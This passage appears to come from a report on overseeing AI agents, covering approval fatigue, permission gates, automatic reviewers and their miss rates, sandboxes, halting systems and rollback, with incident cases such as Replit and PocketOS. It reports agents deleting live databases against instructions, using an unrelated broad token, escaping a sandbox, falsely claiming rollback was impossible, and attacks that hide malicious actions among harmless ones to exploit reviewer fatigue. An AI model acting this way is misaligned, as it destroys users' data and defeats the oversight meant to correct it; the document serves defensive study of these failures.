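| Errors that pass | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The firm is better off, since the number of errors that pass has fallen by four-fifths. Almost none of that improvement comes from the reviewer, who used to catch six errors in a five-day week and now catches one every five weeks. If she spends 30 seconds on each action, reviewing takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. That is less than three hours of work for each error caught with the older agent, and about 83 hours with the newer one. Without the review, 0.2 errors a day would now pass instead of 0.16.

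A tenfold improvement outweighs any amount of complacency, but a smaller one may not. If the newer agent got 1 action in 300 wrong, it would make about 1.33 errors a day. A reviewer who caught 20% of them would let through about 1.07, more than the 0.8 that got through before. With these catch rates, the number of errors has to fall by more than half for fewer to get through.

The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. If each missed error did more than five times as much damage with the newer agent as before, total harm would rise. This could happen if the developers had fixed common, easily recognised mistakes, such as wrongly formatted postcodes, but left unforeseen ones that may be far more harmful, such as losing a batch of a thousand customer records.

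### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) take Bainbridge's argument further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They claim that continued use of agents weakens the attention, judgement and skill people need to oversee them. They blame the way companies build and deploy agents, and think better design could counteract the effect.

People who use agents have to do their own work while judging whether each of the agent's steps is correct, safe and appropriate. They cannot read everything the agent produces, so they rely on quick impressions. Their attention also declines after many routine permission requests, an effect called approval fatigue. Over time, they do less of the underlying work themselves and lose the expertise to judge it. Newcomers who start with agents may never acquire that expertise.

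Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often evaluate agents by how frequently users approve or reject the agents' actions. A tired user may approve a plan because its explanation is fluent. If developers count that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends this, and the next user will look even less closely.

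The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied Polish hospitals that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterward. The doctors were experienced, so this was a decline in an existing skill, as Bainbridge had predicted. But the study was observational, and a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall.

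Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that measured brain activity in people writing essays and found weaker connectivity among those who used a language model. Weaker connectivity during one task doesn't show that people are less able to catch errors, so the colonoscopy result is much more relevant to supervisors.

Neither study involved people supervising agents. The evidence that Mitchell and colleagues offer for their main claims divides roughly as follows:

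| Claim | Evidence from agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors skim and take shortcuts | Two studies of developers who use coding agents | Experiments with AI that gives advice |
| Agents can hide their failures | Tests in which agents invented files or results | Little needed |
| Watching reduces situation awareness | Developers' own accounts | The navigation experiment and research on drone operators |
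| Skills decline with long use | Personal accounts | Colonoscopy and essay writing |
| Training on careless approvals makes oversight worse | None | Research on chatbots that flatter their users |

The first two claims are well supported. The evidence of shortcuts comes partly from interviews with developers that Passi helped conduct, which cannot show whether the same people had been more careful a year earlier. The long-term decline in care, which is central to the argument, is therefore a reasonable inference from other fields. Mitchell and colleagues call for research to test it where people use agents.

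### Keeping reviewers alert and skilled

Many of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose make people think before they see the agent's answer. The migration engineer could write down which of ten similar-looking records she would merge before opening the agent's list. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. At an important step, the software could also prompt her to state the assumption her approval depends on.

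Other remedies change how an organisation arranges work. Staff would regularly do the underlying task without AI, much as Bainbridge wanted operators to spend part of each shift at the controls. They would take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks. Nobody would review work if they stood to benefit from approving it, and managers would drop targets that reward sheer volume. Several of these measures work even when a reviewer has stopped paying attention and hasn't noticed.

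An organisation can also measure how people review. If reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex, reviewers may be paying less attention. A more direct test is to plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues take this idea from airport security, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags.

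Planted errors would help the reviewer of the newer agent. Real errors occur once every five working days, so ten take 50 days to accumulate, and she learns only of those she catches. With one planted error a day, the firm could estimate her catch rate within a few weeks, and she would face six times as many errors as before. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. The firm can reduce that danger by telling reviewers that it plants errors and revealing each one afterwards. It must also ensure that no planted error takes effect. Even then, the test measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error the firm thought to plant.

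Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such measurement is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff. Reviewers who know that short reviews look bad may also leave a page open without reading it. There is also early evidence that users dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI, which gives companies a commercial reason not to offer them.

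### Will the problem solve itself?

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise partway through a longer plan. They also cite users who report losing concentration, and argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The users' reports show that some people struggle now, but not that they will keep struggling. In Anthropic's February data, experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often than newcomers did. This fits the view that people adapt at least as well as the view that they get worse at supervising, although interrupting more often does not prove that experienced users miss fewer errors.

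Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that an explanation can be wrong, and that no display can keep a reviewer from tiring in a long session or give her expertise she lacks. A small browser-agent experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports them, since its clearer display did not help people catch more wrong answers.

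The third objection is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences can't produce those advances if users prefer fluent and agreeable answers to correct ones. The objection is stronger than they suggest, because the arithmetic shows that a sufficiently reliable agent is safer even with an inattentive reviewer.

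The firm still needs to know how reliable the agent is, and an inattentive reviewer's reports are a poor measure of that. With the older agent, she caught 1.2 errors a day, or one for every 333 actions. With the newer one, she catches 0.04 a day, or one for every 10,000. A manager who relied on her reports would conclude that the newer agent is thirty times more reliable, when it is ten times more reliable and she is a third as likely to notice an error.

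## When should an agent have to ask permission?

A reviewer who checks all 400 of an agent's daily actions may catch one error every five weeks. A firm could instead use an approval gate, which makes the agent wait for permission before a few actions and lets the rest run. The gate's value depends on which actions require permission and how well the reviewer judges them.

### How approval gates work

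The harness enforces permission requirements by checking each tool call the model requests against its permission rules before running anything. Telling the model to ask first is a much weaker safeguard. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway.

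The simplest rules are lists. The agent can run commands on an allowed list without asking, can never run commands on a forbidden list, and must ask a person about anything else. The migration engineer might allow the agent to read both databases, forbid it to email customers, and decide the rest herself.

Lists are predictable, but they usually match the wording of a command rather than its effect. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" allows any Python program, including one that empties a database. Trębacz, Arnesen et al. (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of their colleagues at OpenAI had written that rule. One had permanently allowed a command that starts a second agent with its checks switched off.

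A person can also approve a whole plan before the agent starts. People seem to take this more seriously than approving single requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, though some of the rejected plans may just mean that the user had a better idea. Approving a plan also doesn't cover actions the plan leaves out, such as merging 700 customers. Asking for approval partway through a task helps with this and can save time. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming intermediate steps shortened tasks by about 14%, and 81% of participants preferred it.

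A separate language model can review every proposed action and refer only some to a person. Several companies introduced these reviewers because people were approving almost everything.

### Does a high approval rate mean that people have stopped reading?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the rate was 97%. Anthropic links these rates to approval fatigue.

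A high approval rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer has stopped reading requests. If 10 in every 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, while someone who never reads them approves 100%. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which cannot get tired, approved 99.1% of real requests from the company's staff. It also denied 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Its approval rate was high mainly because most of the real requests were harmless.

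A better test is to give people a request they ought to refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an engineer guarding her firm's database would probably do better. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start. But even the early figure is very low for a command meant to be obvious.

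Fatigue is only one reason permission prompts can fail. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. Some prompts also give even a careful reader too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that did not make the effect clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

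### Automatic reviewers and their errors

Anthropic introduced auto mode to address approval fatigue, and this automated check is now Claude Code's default on most paid plans. Actions that only read or search run immediately. Edits to files inside the project folder also run, because developers can normally inspect and reverse them later. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block them. It first makes a quick decision that favours blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. The agent receives the reason for each block, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness prompts the user.

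Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Number | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from staff sessions | 10,000 | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Allowed a dangerous action | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Allowed a dangerous action | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most informative, but it is based on nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

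In the later experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so having a person review those commands would have added very little protection.

Cursor's reviewer can open files before it decides, which helps with commands like `python3 setup.py`, whose effects depend on what the script contains. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, whereas some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. These figures measure convenience, and without a rate of missed dangers they can't show whether the reviewer is any safer.

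OpenAI gives an example of how few decisions people may need to make. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area of the computer and needed no approval. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found another way in four of the denied cases and asked a person in the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, outside researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs on systems that also held other people's jobs. Auto mode allowed 81% of the actions that went too far. This is much higher than Anthropic's 17%, but Ji and colleagues stress that the two figures are not comparable because of the ambiguity in their tasks. More than a third of all the actions that changed something were file edits,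 which never reached the classifier.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to find out where the errors come from. The reviewer in Claude Code allowed 54% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, compared with 80% for Qwen Code's and 93% for Codex's. Stronger models did not reliably help. Of the 143 excessive actions, 132 broke a restriction that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old files without saying that other people's files were off limits.

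When the researchers added the missing restrictions to the requests, the reviewers allowed only 8% to 26% of the same actions. In 384 new runs with the restrictions stated, no agent attempted an action outside its authority. These restrictions were complete and correct because the researchers took them from the answer key, which ordinary users don't have.

The migration engineer also left out a restriction, that customers who share an email address must stay separate, so an automatic reviewer had no way to enforce it. She would probably have refused the merge herself if the harness had shown her two of the married couples, because a person's main advantage over an automatic reviewer may be that she knows what she meant, including what she didn't write down.

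### What a review is worth

A simple rule can help decide when to use that advantage. Asking pays when

chance of harm × chance that the reviewer catches it × loss > cost of the review

Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm and a reviewer would catch the harm half the time. If the harm would cost $10,000, the review is worth 0.001 × 0.5 × $10,000, or $5. If it would cost $100, the review is worth 5 cents. At $60 an hour, $5 pays for five minutes of the reviewer's time and 5 cents pays for three seconds. Most commands take longer than three seconds to understand, so the agent should act without asking when the possible loss is $100.

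The loss from an error is whatever remains after repair. If an engineer can delete a faulty batch and resend it in ten minutes, the error costs her $10 of time, even if the batch covers a thousand valuable customers. The downside of a review includes any delay to the work and any harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses.

Other checks also reduce the value of a review. If an automatic reviewer has already stopped 89% of harmful actions, the chance of harm falls from 0.1% to 0.011%, and the value of the review falls from $5 to 55 cents. If the loss were a million dollars, the review would still be worth $55.

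Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and people may disagree about which actions are risky, but the rule is still useful because losses vary far more than the cost of a review. An engineer can usually tell a $100 mistake from a $100,000 one, even if they can't tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.3% risk.

A more serious weakness of the rule is that it treats each request separately. Every request takes some of the reviewer's attention, so one that looks worthwhile by itself may make her worse at judging the others. Suppose an agent takes 10 actions a day that could each lose $10,000 and 200 that could each lose $100, all with a 0.1% chance of harm. Suppose also that the reviewer catches half of the harmful actions when she sees only the 10 serious ones, but a tenth when she sees all 210.

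| | Ask about the 10 serious actions | Ask about all 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a harmful action | 50% | 10% |
| Average daily loss prevented on serious actions | $50 | $10 |
| Average daily loss prevented on minor actions | $0 | $2 |
| Total | $50 | $12 |

With the 200 extra requests, she spends more time reviewing and prevents $38 less harm a day. For the extra requests to prevent any additional loss, she would have to still catch at least 42% of harmful actions while reading 21 times as many requests.

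Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the same effect on 125 difficult actions. In one version, the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. The system did best when it referred 64% of actions to the reviewer. At that rate, 42% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when it referred everything. Turan assumed the fatigue and did not measure it in people, so the simulation supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

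An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, an attack using 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time when the system referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, but never when it referred 26%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

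### What an approver needs to see

Even a well-chosen request is useless if the approver can't judge it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, set out conditions for a useful checkpoint, which apply to the switch of the firm's website as follows:

- The request must come before the consequence. A report the next morning is too late, because new orders will already be in the new database.
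- It must state the exact effect. "Shall I proceed?" tells the engineer almost nothing. She needs to know which database will receive orders, from what time, and how to switch back.
- The evidence must be independent of the agent. The engineer's own list of missing customer numbers would do.
- A refusal must stop the action. Agents often look for another route after a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, so the harness has to block the switch itself and not just one command that performs it.

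Shi and DiFranzo recommend concentrating attention on actions that are consequential, uncertain or hard to reverse, or that affect other people, rather than doing all of this for every step.

Public descriptions of agents rarely make clear when checkpoints occur or whether the checker is independent. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, manuals and similar documents. They could clearly identify how the agent used its tools in 40 of them, but when a checkpoint occurred in only 6 and whether the checker was independent in only 4. One person did most of the classification, and companies may have controls they do not describe publicly.

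Without independent evidence, a request for approval is just another report by the agent. After losing batch 83, the agent might write, "All 200,000 records copied, counts match. Switch the website?" The engineer could read this carefully and still have no reason to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues therefore argue that a human in the loop is a real solution only if that person can "independently see into the loop".

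Anthropic similarly removes the agent's own messages from what its classifier receives, so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier did worse on actions that overstepped the user's wishes.

But removing tool results can hide facts that a reviewer needs. A command to cancel job 4812 doesn't identify the job's owner, who may be named only in an earlier search result. Yang and colleagues found that, when the user's restrictions were stated, reviewers who lacked such results allowed 60% of the wrongful job cancellations, compared with 4% for reviewers who had them. An approver needs facts from the system that the agent is about to change, but doesn't need the agent's argument for changing it.

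The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a 2026 test in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and pressured its maintainer to approve it. The maintainer could inspect the code instead of relying on the agent's account of it, had the power to reject it, and did so. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The maintainer was also judging a stranger's contribution, which invites more suspicion than a request from an agent that has worked well all week.

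### Should a person approve every action?

Some organisations may prefer to require approval for everything, and some experimental evidence supports this for short tasks. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through the same simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its assigned task, such as reading the person's bank transactions. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, compared with 53.9% when an automatic reviewer handled some actions and referred the rest, and about 40% when people wrote standing rules in advance.

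The standing rules did poorly because people avoided deciding in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked permission for the excessive actions, they approved two-thirds of them.

These results do not fully support requiring approval for every action. The automatic reviewer referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, so its errors cannot explain the slightly lower figure. Excessive actions were also sometimes welcome. Most people were happy for the agent to phone the airport and confirm their flight, which nobody had asked it to do. People who had to approve every action spent less than two and a half minutes on their decisions, so they had little time to get tired.

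Another argument for human approval is that automatic reviewers are unpredictable, though this is a stronger argument for fixed limits on what an agent can reach. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes the developer Simon Willison, who distrusts AI-based protection against planted instructions because it is "non-deterministic by nature". He would rather have the operating system restrict the agent's access. His objection is sound, but it also applies to human approval, since a person who has already answered dozens of prompts is unpredictable too.

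The main argument against compulsory approval is that people bypass it. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. An employer can lock the settings but can't make users read the prompts. In its earlier study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argued that requiring approval of every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, but its experiment with the testers supports the point.

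Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally. If they follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more of the work that could cause serious harm.

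Compulsory approval is therefore easiest to defend when an agent takes few actions and most of them are serious. A finance officer can properly check five large payments a day. The migration agent sends 200 batches, and the engineer can reverse each one while the old database is intact. Asking her to approve every batch would mostly teach her to click "approve" without checking before the agent reaches the website switch.

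Requiring the agent to ask only before the switch would not have prevented the merge. The engineer did not expect the agent to merge anything, so she could not have put merging on a list of actions that needed permission. A rule based on effects could have caught it. If the agent had also been required to stop and ask when the customer count used to expose lost batches was wrong, it would have stopped at the first batch with a merged record, and the engineer would have had a handful of names to check instead of 700.

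## How can an agent be limited, stopped and its actions undone?

Most of an agent's actions run without anyone approving them first, so some harmful ones will take effect. The damage depends on how much the agent can access, how soon someone stops it, and whether anyone can reverse its actions.

### Limits set in advance

An isolated environment, or sandbox, is a closed-off part of a computer system. Programs inside it can reach the rest of the system or the internet only through openings its builders chose. The migration engineer could let the agent practise on copies of both databases inside a sandbox.

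A sandbox fails if its builders overlooked an opening. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that on 20 September an agent in training used a gap in the network filter to send questions to a chatbot on the public internet. OpenAI had begun to strengthen its sandboxes that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described barriers designed so that a single breach would not give access to the internet.

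Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do in the systems it reaches. A credential is a password, key or token that a program presents to get access. The agent's credential for the old database is narrow because it lets the agent read the data but not change it. This protects the database only if the agent can't find a broader credential, such as the engineer's own password left in a file that the agent can read. In August OpenAI also reduced what it calls standing privileges, which are permissions that an account holds even when no task needs them.

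Spending and rate limits cap how much an agent can do in a given period, even when each individual action is permitted. At one batch a minute, a migration of 200 batches would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, but an engineer who checked every five minutes would never be more than about five batches behind. A rate limit does not protect against a single command that deletes everything. A spending limit of $100 per agent allows $1,000 of spending if the agent can start nine others, so the limit should apply to the account they share.

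### Stopping the model and stopping its jobs

A paused agent can later resume where it stopped. In July 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that follows a whole session and looks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if nothing is wrong. A false alarm then delays the run by a few minutes instead of ending it. But pausing can cause harm when the agent is partway through a change. For example, if it has disconnected a firm's website from the old database and not yet connected it to the new one, a pause leaves the firm unable to take orders.

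Redirecting means giving the agent a new instruction while it works. This is the least dependable intervention because the model may not follow the instruction, and the harness can add it only to the next prompt. A command that is already running may finish before then. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found that such corrections often failed.

Stopping the model prevents it from making more decisions, but actions it has already started may continue. Suppose the migration agent has written a script that copies all 200 batches and has started it on the database server. If the engineer closes the agent's window, the script will keep copying because it doesn't need the model. A job scheduled for midnight will still start, and a second agent on another machine may keep working. The engineer has to find and stop each of these separately, and the server's list of running jobs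 is a better guide than anything the agent wrote.

Revoking an agent's access can stop jobs that its supervisor doesn't know about. If she disables the agent's database account, jobs that use it can't open new connections. But many systems check a credential only when a program connects, so she may also have to close existing connections. Disabling the account also won't stop jobs that use a different one.

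OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that uses a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job to be stopped. When that job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and rejects the request. The delay arises because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking them at every request. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

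Control Room also fails closed, which means that if it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. Otherwise, an agent could escape a halt by disabling the system that issues it. But refusing a model's next request does not by itself end a program the model has already launched elsewhere.

Shutting down a model everywhere is harder than halting one job. American lawmakers proposed mandatory "kill switches" after the Hugging Face break-in. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that experts doubt a switch would be enough, because large models run in many data centres built to keep working when any one part fails, and the developer may not control all of those centres.

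### How much an agent does before it stops

Suppose an agent acts every two seconds, and a person needs five minutes to notice that something is wrong. The agent takes 150 actions in that time. If the halt then takes 35 seconds, the limit given in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026, the agent takes about 17 more. Even an instant halt would therefore prevent only about a tenth of the 167 actions.

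Stopping an agent may take longer than five minutes. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detected worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and otherwise they were expected to pause the work. An agent that acts every two seconds could take 1,800 actions in that hour.

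In the September incident, an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. An agent acting every two seconds would have taken 4,500 actions in that time, though the real agent may have worked at a different pace. Detection was fairly quick, and most of the delay occurred because the automatic stop failed and nobody had made sure it would work.

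The speed of the halt matters more once software detects the problem, because most of the remaining delay is then in the halt itself. If a script checks the agent's results every ten seconds and triggers the halt automatically, the agent takes at most about 5 actions before the halt begins and 17 during it.

These figures are numbers of actions, and the loss depends on what the actions do. If each one adds a faulty row to the new database, the engineer has 167 rows to correct. But she gains nothing by preventing the later actions if the first one deletes the database.

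### Rollback and compensation

A rollback needs a copy from before the error. The copy must be recent, somebody must have tested that it can be restored, and the agent must not be able to change or delete it. The untouched old database met these conditions after the merge.

Rollback becomes harder once other people have used the system. Suppose the website has switched over, and at five in the afternoon the engineer discovers an error the agent made at nine that morning. She can restore the database as it was just before nine, but that also removes every order placed since, and she has to enter those again from another record, such as the payments. The later she notices the error, the more orders she has to re-enter.

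Delayed deletion gives people more time to reverse a deletion. When a program asks to delete something, the system hides it at once but erases it only after a few days. Until then, anyone with the right permission can restore it. This makes one of the most dangerous commands fairly harmless, though it uses some extra storage.

A sent email has no rollback, and neither does a payment that the recipient has already spent. Compensation is a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as a refund or a correction. If the agent emails 3,000 customers the wrong renewal date, the engineer can write to them again with the right one, provided that a log shows who received the first message. Some of them may already have cancelled. Compensation usually depends on other people's cooperation, and for some losses, such as a leaked list of customers, it does very little. (Who should pay for what remains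 is a separate question.)

### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a fault in SMARS, a program much simpler than an agent. SMARS took customers' orders for shares and sent smaller orders to the market to fill them. The main record is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, which sets out the findings of the American market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

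*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (Feldman) explains that during an update, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the program's servers, and nobody checked. A script that compared the servers would have found the difference in seconds. The old code on that server had once included a limit that stopped it from sending more orders once the customer's order was filled, but Knight had since moved that feature and never retested the code. Deleting the unused code would have removed the danger.

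Before the market opened, another of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them. Advisor.ca notes that Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, but that they still gave it a chance to fix the problem in time. Knight had not yet lost any money, and a rule that kept the program from trading until someone had cleared the error would have prevented the loss.

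In the 45 minutes after trading began, SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders to the market, which produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. A cap would have been most valuable here, because 212 small orders could never require so many trades. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders, and the positions grew to several billion dollars. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale listed among the lessons that firms need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

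Knight's staff tried to repair the program while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old code on those servers too. They would have done better to disconnect the program first and look for the cause afterwards. If the loss built up evenly, it grew by about $10 million a minute, so with a halt that took 35 seconds to work, Knight would have lost about $6 million after somebody ordered it.

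Knight could undo few of the trades because the exchanges let most of them stand. It had to sell the shares at a loss, and the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that this brought the firm close to bankruptcy.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

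The freeze was only text in a prompt, so it worked only as long as the model followed it. If the agent's database account had lacked permission to delete, the database would have rejected the command. The agent was also developing the application directly on live data. If it had used a separate development copy, the same command would have destroyed nothing of value. Masad announced soon afterwards that Replit would automatically separate development and live databases.

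Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it had happened, so a stop button would not have saved the data. The agent then told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he would have given up data he could still recover, which is a good reason for supervisors to know how to restore a system without the agent's help.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking management software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, says an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for tests. So PocketOS already had the separation that Replit introduced after Lemkin's loss.

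The agent ran into a problem with its credentials and decided to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything, including deletion. The agent used it to delete the volume that held the live database. A token that covered only web addresses would have prevented the loss, and so would a sandbox that kept the file out of the agent's reach.

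The deletion took nine seconds, so a 35-second halt would have finished 26 seconds too late even if someone had ordered it the moment the deletion began. Railway's interface carried out the deletion on a single request with no waiting period, although Railway delayed deletions elsewhere in its service.

Railway also kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared with the database. The most recent separate copy that Crane could find was three months old. His staff began helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, a slow and incomplete form of compensation. Railway was later able to restore the data because it had its own disaster backups, which neither the agent nor PocketOS could touch. It also added the delay to the part of its interface that the agent had used.

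### Oversight before the agent acts

The measures that would have helped most in these cases had to be in place before anything went wrong. In September 2026, Baum and colleagues built a general theory on this idea, and they call it anticipatory oversight. In their theory, the supervisor controls the agent mostly through the conditions she sets before it starts.

Their argument rests partly on harm that no single action reveals. Their imaginary agent handles messages for the head of a research group and also declines meetings for her. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a full calendar or an unfamiliar name. Over a week, however, most refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice, and she cares a great deal about supervising them. She might have approved every refusal if she had reviewed them one by one. She can recognise the pattern as a failure only if she has decided beforehand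 what the agent should protect.

Baum and colleagues call the written conditions a normative agenda and divide its contents into four kinds. For the migration they might look like this:

| Content | Example from the migration | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Every customer in the old database appears once in the new one | The model, with a comparison of the databases afterwards |
| Authorisation boundaries | The agent may read the old database but not change it | The permissions of its account |
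| Considerations | Two people who share a mailbox are still two customers | The model's own judgement |
| Escalation triggers | Stop and ask if a batch of 1,000 does not add 1,000 customers | A script that counts after each batch |

An agenda counts as oversight only if the agent responds to it, which for Baum and colleagues means that the agent would behave differently if the agenda were different. The engineer can test this in a sandbox by changing one rule and running the same task again. The response can come partly from the model's training and partly from restrictions built into the agent or placed around it. Without a working mechanism, an agenda is what Baum and colleagues call "articulated intent without operative anticipatory oversight", as Lemkin's freeze was.

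One objection is that controls written in advance seem to fail in surprising cases, where people need them most, because nobody can foresee every situation. The engineer did not expect her agent to merge customers, and nobody at PocketOS expected a test job to end in a search for tokens.

Baum and colleagues reply that the agenda does not have to be complete. They think a complete one is impossible, because a good rule can stop applying when a new fact appears. For example, an agent may be right to decline unexpected requests from journalists, but not when the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator. They ask instead for an explicit first version that people revise as the agent's behaviour shows what they left out. The supervisor can start from the rules that come with her job, such as her employer's policy on confidential work, and try out a draft in simulation. The escalation triggers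 return some of the unforeseen cases to her, for instance when a situation is new or the agent is uncertain.

This is a good answer when the first failure does little damage, as with the merge, but a weaker one for PocketOS, which might not have survived long enough to revise anything. Triggers based on uncertainty also have a weakness, because something has to detect the uncertainty, and the agent that merged 700 customers reported its result without any sign of doubt. The count in the last row of the table works however confident the agent is.

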